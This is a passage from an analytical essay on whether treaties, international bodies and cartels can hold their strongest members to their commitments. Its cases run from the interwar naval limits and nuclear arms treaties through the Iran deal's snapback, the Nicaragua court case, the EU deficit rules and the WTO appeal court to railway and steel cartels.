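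The treaty carried a kind of penalty for leaving, because one power's notice ended it for everyone. By giving notice, Japan freed the United States to build without limit, and American and British leaders were confident of winning any race. That should have deterred Tokyo, but the admirals who made the decision cared more about parity and one decisive battle than about Japan's chances in a long shipbuilding race.

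The scrapped battleships could not be recovered, and Guam and the Philippines were still poorly defended in 1941. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison bitterly blamed the treaties for those poor defences. The practice of giving notice lasted a little longer, as Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 that still obliged them to share details of a ship before building it.

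### Three nuclear treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, with 100 interceptors per area, and in 1974 they cut this to one area each. If neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither needed to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and its own advantage at the same time in these talks.

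Satellites were enough to check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In the 1980s the United States complained that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty survived that serious breach, but ended later because the United States no longer wanted it. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. He had no new breach to complain of, and said that the United States had to defend itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

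In 1972 the Soviet Union could have answered American missile defences with hundreds of extra missiles. Russia was far weaker in 2001, when the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but no threat to Russian security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia renounced START II, a missile treaty that had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as Russia's reply. If a government gives each year nine-tenths the weight of the year before, it counts a loss sixteen years away at less than a fifth of its size. At that rate, even a reply that Washington had foreseen would have done little to deter it from leaving.

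By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. That was fewer than the 100 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had allowed at a single site, although the treaty would have forbidden using the 44 to defend the whole country. Cost and technical difficulty had kept the number low even though no legal limit remained.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep count of them. Coe and Vaynman recount that American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept the same Soviet access to American factories. The final treaty allowed resident inspectors at one missile plant in each country. A sensor at the Soviet plant could show whether a departing missile was of a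 banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. The treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, so the United States could not send inspectors when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia said that the missile, the 9M729, could not fly as far as 500 kilometres, where the ban began, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's canister on display. American officials stayed away because nobody could determine the missile's range by looking at a parked launcher. The United States gave six months'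 notice of withdrawal in February and left the treaty in August.

The accusation was serious, and NATO's members supported it. But Washington also had a second reason to leave. President Trump had complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five years between accusation and exit fit that argument, though leaving sooner would also have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

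The INF Treaty's most lasting result was the destruction of missiles. Russia promised not to deploy new ones unless the United States did, but withdrew the promise in August 2025, nine months after firing an intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. Later treaties on long-range weapons adopted the INF Treaty's inspection methods.

The last of these was New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

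Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. Some American experts wanted a short extension that depended on Russia negotiating about weapons outside the treaty, but the Biden administration agreed to the full five years without conditions, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In August 2022, six months into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. He claimed that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He had other motives, including pressure on Washington over the war, but Coe and Vaynman's model would predict such a complaint when a monitoring state is also helping someone attack the state it monitors.

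The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Washington responded by withholding its own data. Both governments said they would respect the numerical limits, but each now had to judge the other's compliance mainly by satellite.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no second extension. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, reports that Trump rejected the offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. By August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*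 (2026) that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but agreed no limits, and negotiations on limits had still not begun in early December. The United States and Russia had built their forces to fit New START, and adding submarines or missile fields takes years. But each can load stored warheads onto existing missiles much sooner, so the Arms Control Association wants them to pledge not to do so.

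Trachtenberg (2025) offers a simpler explanation in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*: the United States wants stability and its opponents want to overturn the existing order, so meaningful agreements between them are impossible. Japan in 1934 and Russia after 2022 fit this account quite well, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles or why the United States itself ended the ABM Treaty.

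### The Iran deal and its snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had a far more elaborate enforcement procedure than any of these treaties. Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

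International inspectors watched Iran's nuclear plants continuously but had no routine access to its military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this limit, arguing that easy access might have helped the United States choose bombing targets and that Iran could hardly have agreed to it.

If inspectors asked to see a suspicious site and Iran objected, the two sides had fourteen days to settle the matter. If they failed, it went to the Joint Commission, an enforcement committee with one seat each for Iran, the six powers and the European Union. The commission had seven days to decide, by at least five of its eight votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the three European governments and the EU together held five votes, so they could overrule Iran even if Russia and China supported it.

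A charge that someone had broken the deal followed a longer route:

1. The accuser took the complaint to the Joint Commission, which had fifteen days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers could then take fifteen days more. A three-member panel could also give a non-binding opinion, which the commission had five days to consider.
3. An accuser who was still dissatisfied, and who judged the breach significant, could stop keeping its own promises and notify the UN Security Council.
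4. The council then had thirty days to pass a resolution *keeping* the old UN sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned.

The last step reversed the effect of the veto. New sanctions normally need nine of the council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them, so Russia or China could have protected Iran indefinitely. Under snapback, continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes and no veto, so Britain, France or the United States could each restore the sanctions alone, and no ally of Iran could stop them.

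The Iran nuclear deal's enforcement terms could not penalise the United States. If Washington broke its promises, Iran could complain to the deal's commission and then stop complying itself, but the only UN sanctions the deal could restore were those on Iran. The deal was also a political agreement, not a treaty ratified by the Senate, so a new president could abandon it. Trump did so on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. The United States also threatened to sanction foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms left even though their governments wanted the deal to survive. Britain, France and Germany set up a special payment channel to get round the sanctions, but it completed only one transaction.

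Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the UN resolution still named the United States as a participant. Most Security Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal, and the UN sanctions were not restored. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

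Britain, France and Germany still had the right to use snapback until 18 October 2025, and they notified the council on 28 August. A resolution to continue the relief got only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned eight days later. The procedure had worked as intended, despite the objections of two permanent members.

The snapback did not bring Iran back to the limits. The restored measures included an arms embargo and a ban on enrichment, the EU reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran's currency fell to a record low. But American sanctions had already cut the country off from most Western banks and trade, so Iran had little more to lose. Russia and China declared the snapback void and said they would not apply it. In November, after a critical vote by the governors of the UN's nuclear agency, Iran cancelled an inspection arrangement it had made two months earlier. Making a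 penalty automatic settles whether the punishers will act, but it can't make the penalty large. It also gives the punished party no reason to return unless someone can credibly offer relief again, which was hard to do after 2018.

Little of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal's physical effect lasted. Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia that year but later made more. It also filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete, which was harder to undo. Inspectors kept their records of the programme from before their access narrowed, but these became less useful with every month that inspectors could not visit.

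### Does the right to leave weaken a treaty?

Japan in 1934 and the United States in 2001 and 2019 withdrew lawfully by giving the notice their treaties required, and New START expired. Counting only violations would miss most of the ways these limits ended.

A withdrawal clause also lowers the chance of punishment, q in the repeated-dealing condition, for a party that follows the proper steps. Davis's telegram shows that an injured party decided against even a public rebuke because Japan had followed the rules. The nuclear treaties require a withdrawing party to say that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but the party judges for itself whether they have.

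However, governments may not sign a treaty without a withdrawal clause. Suppose a state thinks a treaty will probably be worth 10 to it, but sees a 20 percent chance that circumstances will change and it will lose 50 by keeping to the limits. If it can never leave, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and it refuses. If it can leave after a notice period, during which it would lose 5, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and it signs. Its partner then gets a weaker promise instead of none.

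A withdrawal clause weakens an agreement with a very strong party less than it seems to, because omitting the clause would not have kept that party in. The Iran deal had no withdrawal clause, and the United States left by presidential announcement. Russia stopped inspections under New START without invoking the treaty's withdrawal clause. Germany had no lawful way out of the Versailles limits, so it violated them secretly until it was ready to do so openly. Japan could lawfully leave its naval treaty, and it gave its rivals two years' notice.

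The value of that warning depends on breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build or deploy the weapons a treaty had limited. Two years' notice was useful when a battleship took longer than that to build, since Japan's rivals could start their own ships before its new ones were at sea. The ABM Treaty's six months was short, but the United States needed until 2004 to install its first new interceptors. New START's three months would have been much less help against a country loading stored warheads onto missiles it already had. If the notice period is longer than the breakout time, any inspections continue throughout a buildup begun on the day of notice, so the other parties can see it and respond before they have lost anything. Otherwise, they have to track the rest of the buildup with their own intelligence, which is easier for battleships than for stored warheads.

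## Do international bodies restrain their strongest members?

Under most arms treaties, each government judged for itself whether its rival had cheated. A standing court or council should do better, since it can hear both sides and give one verdict for everyone else to act on. But a dominant party often has a vote on the body that judges it, helps choose the judges or provides much of its funding. The barons of 1215 tried the opposite, a committee in which King John had no say, and it lasted less than three months.

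### The veto at the United Nations

The UN Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) each hold the veto that snapback was designed to get round. It covers every decision that isn't procedural, including whether to impose sanctions or authorise war. The Council therefore can't punish one of the five, or a country that one of them wants to protect.

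The usual defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined without it. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, quotes the jurist Richard Goldstone, who sees "no question" about this. The founders had watched the League of Nations lose great powers. It expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Stalin brought this up when he insisted on a broad veto. Another argument is that using force against a great power would mean a very large war. The Security Council authorised the defence of South Korea in 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting it, and within months the American-led UN force was fighting China.

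James accepts that the veto mattered but denies that it had to take its present form. Who would hold it and what it would cover remained open until the last days of the San Francisco conference in 1945. The United States and Britain had once wanted any party to a dispute to abstain. The compromise with Stalin kept that rule for votes on peaceful settlement but dropped it for votes on enforcement.

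The League's history also suggests that the standard defence is incomplete. Every member of its Council had a veto, partly because President Wilson hoped this would satisfy the US Senate. The Senate rejected the treaty anyway, with senators objecting to Article X, which seemed to commit the country to defending other members' borders whatever the Council decided. A veto over future decisions does little to reassure a state that fears the duties it takes on by joining.

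The Security Council is, by design, nearly useless for restraining its five permanent members. In return, the other 188 UN members get a body that can act against any of them when the five agree, and a place where the five keep talking. This may well be a good arrangement, even though it does not bind the strongest members.

### Nicaragua takes the United States to court

No state can veto a ruling by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, so the court offered a better chance of a ruling against a permanent member. It can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. In 1946 the United States consented in advance to most kinds of dispute, which is known as accepting compulsory jurisdiction, and promised to give six months' notice before withdrawing that consent.

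In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and had mines laid in the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, according to *The World Court Decision* (Zamora, 1991), Secretary of State George Shultz had written to the UN to exclude Central American disputes from the United States' consent to the court's jurisdiction. Zamora was one of Nicaragua's lawyers and writes as a partisan, but the letter was clearly meant to block the suit. The judges held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised before ending its consent, and took the case.

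According to the International Court of Justice's own overview, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the United States contested jurisdiction, lost in November 1984, and announced in January that it would take no further part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, Ende (1986) thinks the main reason was probably the administration's belief that the judges were hostile. Ende considered the withdrawal unwarranted because the United States could have addressed its complaint by adding new reservations to its consent.

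On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua, used force against it and violated its sovereignty. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations. The court's press summary, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), shows a vote of twelve to three on most points. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, was usually one of the three. But even he agreed that laying mines without warning shipping was unlawful, so hostility to Washington can't explain all the findings.

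The UN Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and Nicaragua went to the Council twice. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* records the same result on 31 July and 28 October, with eleven members in favour, three abstaining and only the United States against. The October draft called for little more than "full and immediate compliance" with the ruling (United Nations, 1986). Britain and France, both US allies, were two of the three members that abstained in July, according to the German journal Vereinte Nationen (1987).

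Nicaragua still had its claim for money. In March 1988 it asked for $12.2 billion, including $900 million for people killed and wounded and $2.55 billion for lost development. The United States did not reply, and the court never set a sum. The Sandinistas lost the election of February 1990. In April, before leaving office, they passed a law forbidding any government to drop the case unless Washington paid at least the full amount. Zamora reports that the new National Assembly repealed the law in June 1991, arguing partly that Nicaragua could not make the United States pay.

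On 12 September 1991 Nicaragua withdrew its claim, citing agreements with the United States on economic development in its letter to the court (*Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States*, 1992). Two weeks later the court closed the case, and the Los Angeles Times' *$260-Million Debt Pardoned by U.S* (1991) reported that Washington had forgiven $259.5 million of Nicaraguan debt. That is about 2 percent of the claim, though the claim was Nicaragua's own figure and the judges might have awarded far less. American aid had also resumed. Nicaragua could not enforce its judgment and needed its strong neighbour's help, so it gave up the case in exchange for that help.

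The US Congress probably did more than the court to restrain American policy because, unlike the court, it controlled US funding for the contras. It cut off military aid in 1984, voted to restore it in the summer of the judgment, and refused more in February 1988.

Yet the United States did not leave the court completely. It could still be sued under particular treaties, and it sued Italy there itself in 1987. It has since withdrawn from some of those commitments one at a time, which makes a complete exit unnecessary. In 2005, after losing a case about foreigners on death row, it left the agreement that had allowed the suit. In 2018, on the day the court ruled for Iran under a 1955 treaty, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty.

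### France, Germany and the 3 percent limit

France and Germany could not veto the European Union's budget rules, and neither wanted to leave. The rules began with the treaty that created the euro, which required members to keep annual government deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Germany feared that free-spending neighbours would weaken the new currency. Its finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted automatic penalties, but other governments insisted that ministers should decide whether to impose them. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 left that decision to ministers.

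The procedure had several stages:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reported that a country had gone over the limit.
2. The Council, made up of the members' finance ministers, decided whether the deficit was excessive and recommended a correction.
3. If the country did too little, the Council could give it formal notice to take specific measures.
4. If it ignored the notice, the Council could demand a deposit of up to 0.5 percent of GDP, which would normally become a fine after two years.

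A deficit of 4 percent of GDP meant a deposit of 0.3 percent of GDP, which for Germany was more than €6 billion. The penalty was serious on paper, and the accused country could not vote on giving notice or imposing the penalty.

By 2003 both France and Germany were running deficits of around 4 percent. The Commission asked the Council to give each of them notice, though it offered an extra year to comply. The ministers met on 25 November. Larger countries had more votes, and on this question only euro members could vote. The country facing notice could not vote on its own case, which left 60 votes, and notice needed two-thirds of them, or 40. France and Germany could each cast 10 votes on the other's case, and Italy, which had budget troubles of its own, had another 10. In either case, two countries with 10 votes each could block the decision if any third country joined them, even Luxembourg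 with its 2 votes.

They blocked it. The ministers then adopted their own text, which suspended the procedure and recorded French and German promises to make smaller cuts. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voted against it. Excluding the accused from the vote was a sensible precaution against one offender, but it failed when there were two. Cartel committees have a similar weakness, since the producers who sit on them may all be tempted to cheat.

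The Council had been firmer with smaller members. In 2001 ministers publicly reprimanded Ireland for a budget they thought too expansionary, although Ireland was running a surplus. In 2002 Portugal became the first country to go through the deficit procedure. It raised its sales tax and brought the deficit down, partly with one-off measures. The contrast is imperfect, because Ireland ignored its reprimand and ministers had spared both Germany and Portugal a formal warning earlier in 2002. But Portugal had only 5 votes, and few of its neighbours expected to need its support.

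The Commission sued the Council and partly won in July 2004. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ministers' text because the Council could not invent its own procedure or rewrite its earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. But the court also held that when a vote fails to reach the required majority, there is no decision to annul, so nobody could make the Council act. France and Germany paid nothing, and in 2005 governments loosened the pact.

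After the euro crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule for fines. Under laws passed in 2011, a fine that the Commission proposes takes effect unless a weighted majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. As with the Iran deal's snapback, the penalty now applies if members fail to agree. But the change gave the Commission the decision that ministers used to avoid, and the Commission avoided it too. In 2016 it proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said "because it is France" when asked that year why France kept getting leeway.

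Both large countries eventually got back under 3 percent, but faster growth helped, so this is weak evidence that the pact worked. In 2009 Germany wrote a stricter limit into its own constitution, which suggests that it still believed in the rule and had balked at applying it to itself in a bad year.

### An appeal court without judges

Before the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded in 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling. The WTO's designers removed that veto, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner may raise tariffs against it.

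For some years the WTO's dispute system restrained the United States. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. The EU's threat was believable because its market was large and the ruling made retaliation lawful.

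The designers had left each member one veto, over the appointment of judges. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. As terms ran out, the body fell below three judges. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 2026) dates the loss of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019. The Biden administration did not reverse the policy, as Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* points out, so a change of president can't be the whole explanation.

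Lower panels still hear cases when the appeal court has no members, but their rulings can't take effect while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this in February 2026, after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Other countries, including Indonesia, have done the same.

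The Appellate Body still had no judges in late 2026. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 November at which Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time. The United States refused. It said the judges had created obligations that members never agreed to, and that it had identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. The complaint has some merit, because members could overrule the judges only through procedures that in practice needed near-universal agreement. Still, blocking every appointment for nine years is a way of ending enforcement.

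At the same meeting the United States objected to a panel on its new tariffs of 25 and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods. It can delay the panel only once, but if it loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. This works for the members that join, but the United States has not joined.

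### Why a leading state might bind itself

The political scientist John Ikenberry thinks that leading states often accept real limits out of self-interest. *After Victory* (2001) starts with a state that has just won a great war. It could use its power to take whatever it wants, but weaker states would then resist or combine against it, and it would have to spend resources making them comply. If it agrees to rules and gives others a say, they have less to fear and cooperate more willingly. It gives up some gains now but needs fewer resources to lead. The rules may also keep favouring it after its power has declined, because other states will have built their policies around them.

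Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which founded or led the UN, NATO and the trade system. He adds that democracies are better at committing to restraint because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials. The argument resembles Myerson's model, in which a leader gains recruits by submitting to a court of captains.

An invented example shows where Ikenberry's argument could fail. A leading state that dominates others takes 10 a year and spends 4 forcing them to comply, which leaves 6. Under shared rules it takes 8 and spends 1, which leaves 7, so it is better off accepting restraint. Suppose it then starts to ignore the rules, and its partners keep cooperating for a while out of habit or need. It takes 10 and still spends only 1, which leaves 9 a year until they stop and 6 a year after that. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, cheating leaves the state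 worse off if its partners stop within three years, but better off if they take four or more. Ikenberry's argument therefore depends on the partners noticing quickly and having alternatives to cooperating with it.

The steel case fits Ikenberry's argument well, because the EU was ready to respond within weeks. In the Nicaragua case, America's main allies abstained and carried on as before, so defiance had few consequences for Washington. Germany is harder to fit to the argument, because it wrote the deficit rules to lock in its own preferences, as Ikenberry would expect, but then found a majority that would excuse it from following them.

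A sceptical reading of the years after 1945 is that fear of the Soviet Union held the American alliances together, and the institutions merely gave them a formal structure. The alliances outlasted the Soviet Union, which counts against the strongest version of this view.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term is the hardest test so far. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and that month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. In 2025 it raised tariffs on imports from almost every country, far above the limits it had accepted at the WTO. Ikenberry warned in 2017 that the most powerful state was sabotaging the order it had built, and so conceded that an order's advantages don't guarantee that its leading state will value them. This is the type shift problem, and elections make it a regular risk in the democracies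 that Ikenberry considers best at binding themselves.

The administration did keep its Security Council seat. It vetoed two draft resolutions on a ceasefire in Gaza in 2025, then asked the Council that November to approve its own plan for the territory. Ikenberry's reasoning explains this use of the Council quite well, since the approval made it easier for other countries to contribute troops and money. But the example doesn't show a leading state accepting restraint, because the Council was serving the administration's interests.

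Most partners did not retaliate. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports, and weeks earlier NATO's members had promised the large increase in defence spending that Trump demanded. These allies depended on American protection and could not replace it soon. China did retaliate, with tariffs of its own and restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American factories needed and could not easily buy elsewhere. By mid-May 2025 both governments had cut their tariffs sharply.

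The other effective check was domestic. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The administration turned to other laws, including the one it used for the Brazilian duties, so the ruling mainly slowed the policy.

Partners have started looking for alternatives. In January 2026 the EU signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, after about twenty-five years of negotiation, and concluded another with India, after talks that began in 2007. Neither agreement supplies the military protection that Europe depends on, and that dependence kept Europe from retaliating in 2025.

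## When do cartels hold their largest producer to its quota?

Producers form a cartel by agreeing to sell less, or to charge more, so that all of them earn more. Once the price has risen, each can earn still more by secretly selling extra, and no court will help the others stop it. Price-fixing between companies is now illegal in the United States and the European Union. Many countries used to allow it, but *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) notes that even there, members could not rely on a third party to enforce the agreement. They could meet openly, audit one another's books and set fines, but they had to find their own way to collect them.

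Cartels therefore face much the same problem as the parties to a treaty, and the data on them are better. Economists have records of hundreds of cartels, often with prices and tonnages.

### Cheating that looks like bad luck

The economist George Stigler, in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), saw secret price-cutting as the main danger to a cartel. When a seller secretly offers a discount and wins a customer, his rivals know only that they have lost one. Since customers come and go anyway, the rivals have to guess whether their losses are too large to be chance. Stigler thought fixing each seller's market share was probably the best defence, because a seller who exceeds his share has clearly sold too much, whatever price he charged.

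Stigler expected most cartels to collapse because their members would be tempted to cheat. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel could police itself even when its members see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. In their model, the firms agree in advance on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete freely for a set number of periods and then return to their quotas.

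If these price wars hurt enough, nobody cheats. The wars still happen, because demand sometimes falls and lowers the price even when no one has cheated. The firms then punish one another, although each can infer that the others have probably kept to the agreement, because if they ignored a low price, the next one might be the result of cheating.

An invented example shows what it costs firms to deter cheating with price wars. Each firm earns 10 per period under the quotas and 4 during a price war, and values profit in the next period at nine-tenths of profit in this one. Without wars, the present value of its profits would be 100. Suppose the price falls below the trigger 10 percent of the time when everyone complies, and 50 percent of the time when one firm cheats. Wars of three periods then deter cheating for a one-time gain of up to about 4.7, but reduce the present value of each firm's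 profits to 88. Wars of six periods deter cheating for gains of up to 7.1, but reduce that value to 82.

Better monitoring helps a cartel more than longer price wars. If it cuts false alarms to 2 percent and raises the chance of detecting a cheat to 80 percent, price wars of three periods deter cheating that would gain up to about 10.9, and the firm's profits are worth 97. Levenstein and Suslow find that successful cartels tend to spend money on monitoring their members and try hard to avoid price wars.

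### The railways out of Chicago

The best-studied test of this theory is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of the railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the East Coast. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data on its prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886. Because trade press reports of price wars were not always reliable, Porter estimated a statistical model of demand and pricing and used it to classify each week as cooperative or competitive.

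Porter rejected the hypothesis that a single pricing rule fitted every week, as it would have if prices had moved only because demand and costs changed. In cooperative weeks, prices were about 66 percent higher and shipments about a third lower, so the railways earned roughly 11 percent more revenue.

Porter's result shows that the railways moved in and out of cooperation, but does less to explain why. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compared the trigger theory with the rival theory that cartels struggle most during booms because there is more business to steal. Its estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter's trigger theory. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) later added weekly grain prices from Chicago and New York to Porter's model to account for demand changes that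 the railways could foresee. Ships on the Great Lakes also competed for the grain, and unusually low shipping rates help explain some of the unstable periods.

Customers learned to exploit the price wars. Levenstein and Suslow report that grain brokers stored their goods in Chicago until the cartel next broke down. Some of the grain shipped during a price war had therefore been held back from earlier weeks, which probably exaggerates the difference in shipments between weeks with a price war and weeks without one.

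This became the standard example of a cartel held together by price wars, which is odd because Levenstein and Suslow call it the least stable cartel in their nineteen case studies. They count three episodes of cooperation among these railways, lasting 1.7 years on average. In the 1960s, Paul MacAvoy studied the railway cartels and concluded that they failed because their members could not prevent cheating. The statistics can't show whether price wars held the cartel together, because a price war looks much the same whether it is a planned punishment or a collapse.

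### How long cartels last, and what ends them

Across the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow collected, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, but many broke up within a year and others survived for decades. The nineteen case studies cover fifty episodes, with a mean length of fourteen years and a median of six. The longest, the diamond cartel built around De Beers, ran for a hundred years before its first breakdown.

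Cheating matters less than Stigler expected. In four large samples of international cartels, cheating and internal disagreement together ended between 24 and 59 percent of episodes. In the case studies, which separate the two, cheating ended only three of the fifty episodes, while bargaining problems ended about a quarter and the arrival of new producers just over a third. A member that wants a larger quota can demand one openly instead of cheating, and a strong member is well placed to do so.

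These figures have a serious limitation, because they cover only the cartels that can be studied. Some samples contain cartels that prosecutors chose to pursue, and others contain cartels whose records survived. Levenstein and Suslow say that nobody knows whether undetected cartels resemble detected ones. Attempts that fail within weeks leave little trace, which makes cartels look more durable than they are. But very well-run secret cartels may also be missing from the data, which would make cartels look less durable than they are.

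A strong producer may not join at all. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), which covers 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, describes a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive. Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join, and the cartel soon had little effect on prices. One member, Rhône-Poulenc, later reported it to the authorities in return for leniency, but did not disclose a more profitable cartel it also belonged to.

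### Fining Germany

The International Steel Cartel of 1926 put a price on disobedience and applied it to its strongest member. Steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar, which was still separate from Germany, agreed to share out their total output. Barbezat (1989), in *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933*, gives the original quotas, which divided 25.278 million tons a year:

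| Member | Share of output (percent) |
|---|---|
| Germany | 40.45 |
| France | 31.89 |
| Belgium | 12.57 |
| Luxembourg | 8.55 |
| Saar | 6.54 |

If the members raised the total, Germany's share would also grow, to a maximum of 43.18 percent at 29.278 million tons. Each national group paid $1 into a common fund for every ton it made and $4 for every ton above its quota. A group that fell short received $2 from the fund for each missing ton.

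The German mills were in a slump when the members negotiated the quotas, and they soon wanted to produce far more. Germany made about 16.3 million tons of steel in 1927, 29 percent more than the 12.6 million that even its maximum share of the 29.278 million tons would have allowed. At $4 a ton, the fine on the excess would have been nearly $15 million.

The Germans threatened to leave before their bill grew that large. In February 1927, little more than four months after the cartel began, *Big Steel Trust* (1927), a cable report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reported that they would go in April unless they got a bigger share. They complained that the falling franc had given French mills an unexpected advantage. Within days the other members gave way and agreed that Germany would pay less into the fund in return for limiting its exports to France, according to *Continental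 Steel Trust* (1927) in the Press, a Christchurch newspaper.

The fines kept shrinking. Barbezat describes a sliding scale from 1928 that charged members only $1 a ton on production up to 7.5 percent over quota, $2 from there to 10 percent, and the original $4 only beyond that. A second, gentler scale charged $1 between 7.5 and 28 percent over quota and the full $4 only above 30.8 percent. This scale most likely applied to the Germans, because it would have spared them the full rate on almost all of their excess production in 1927.

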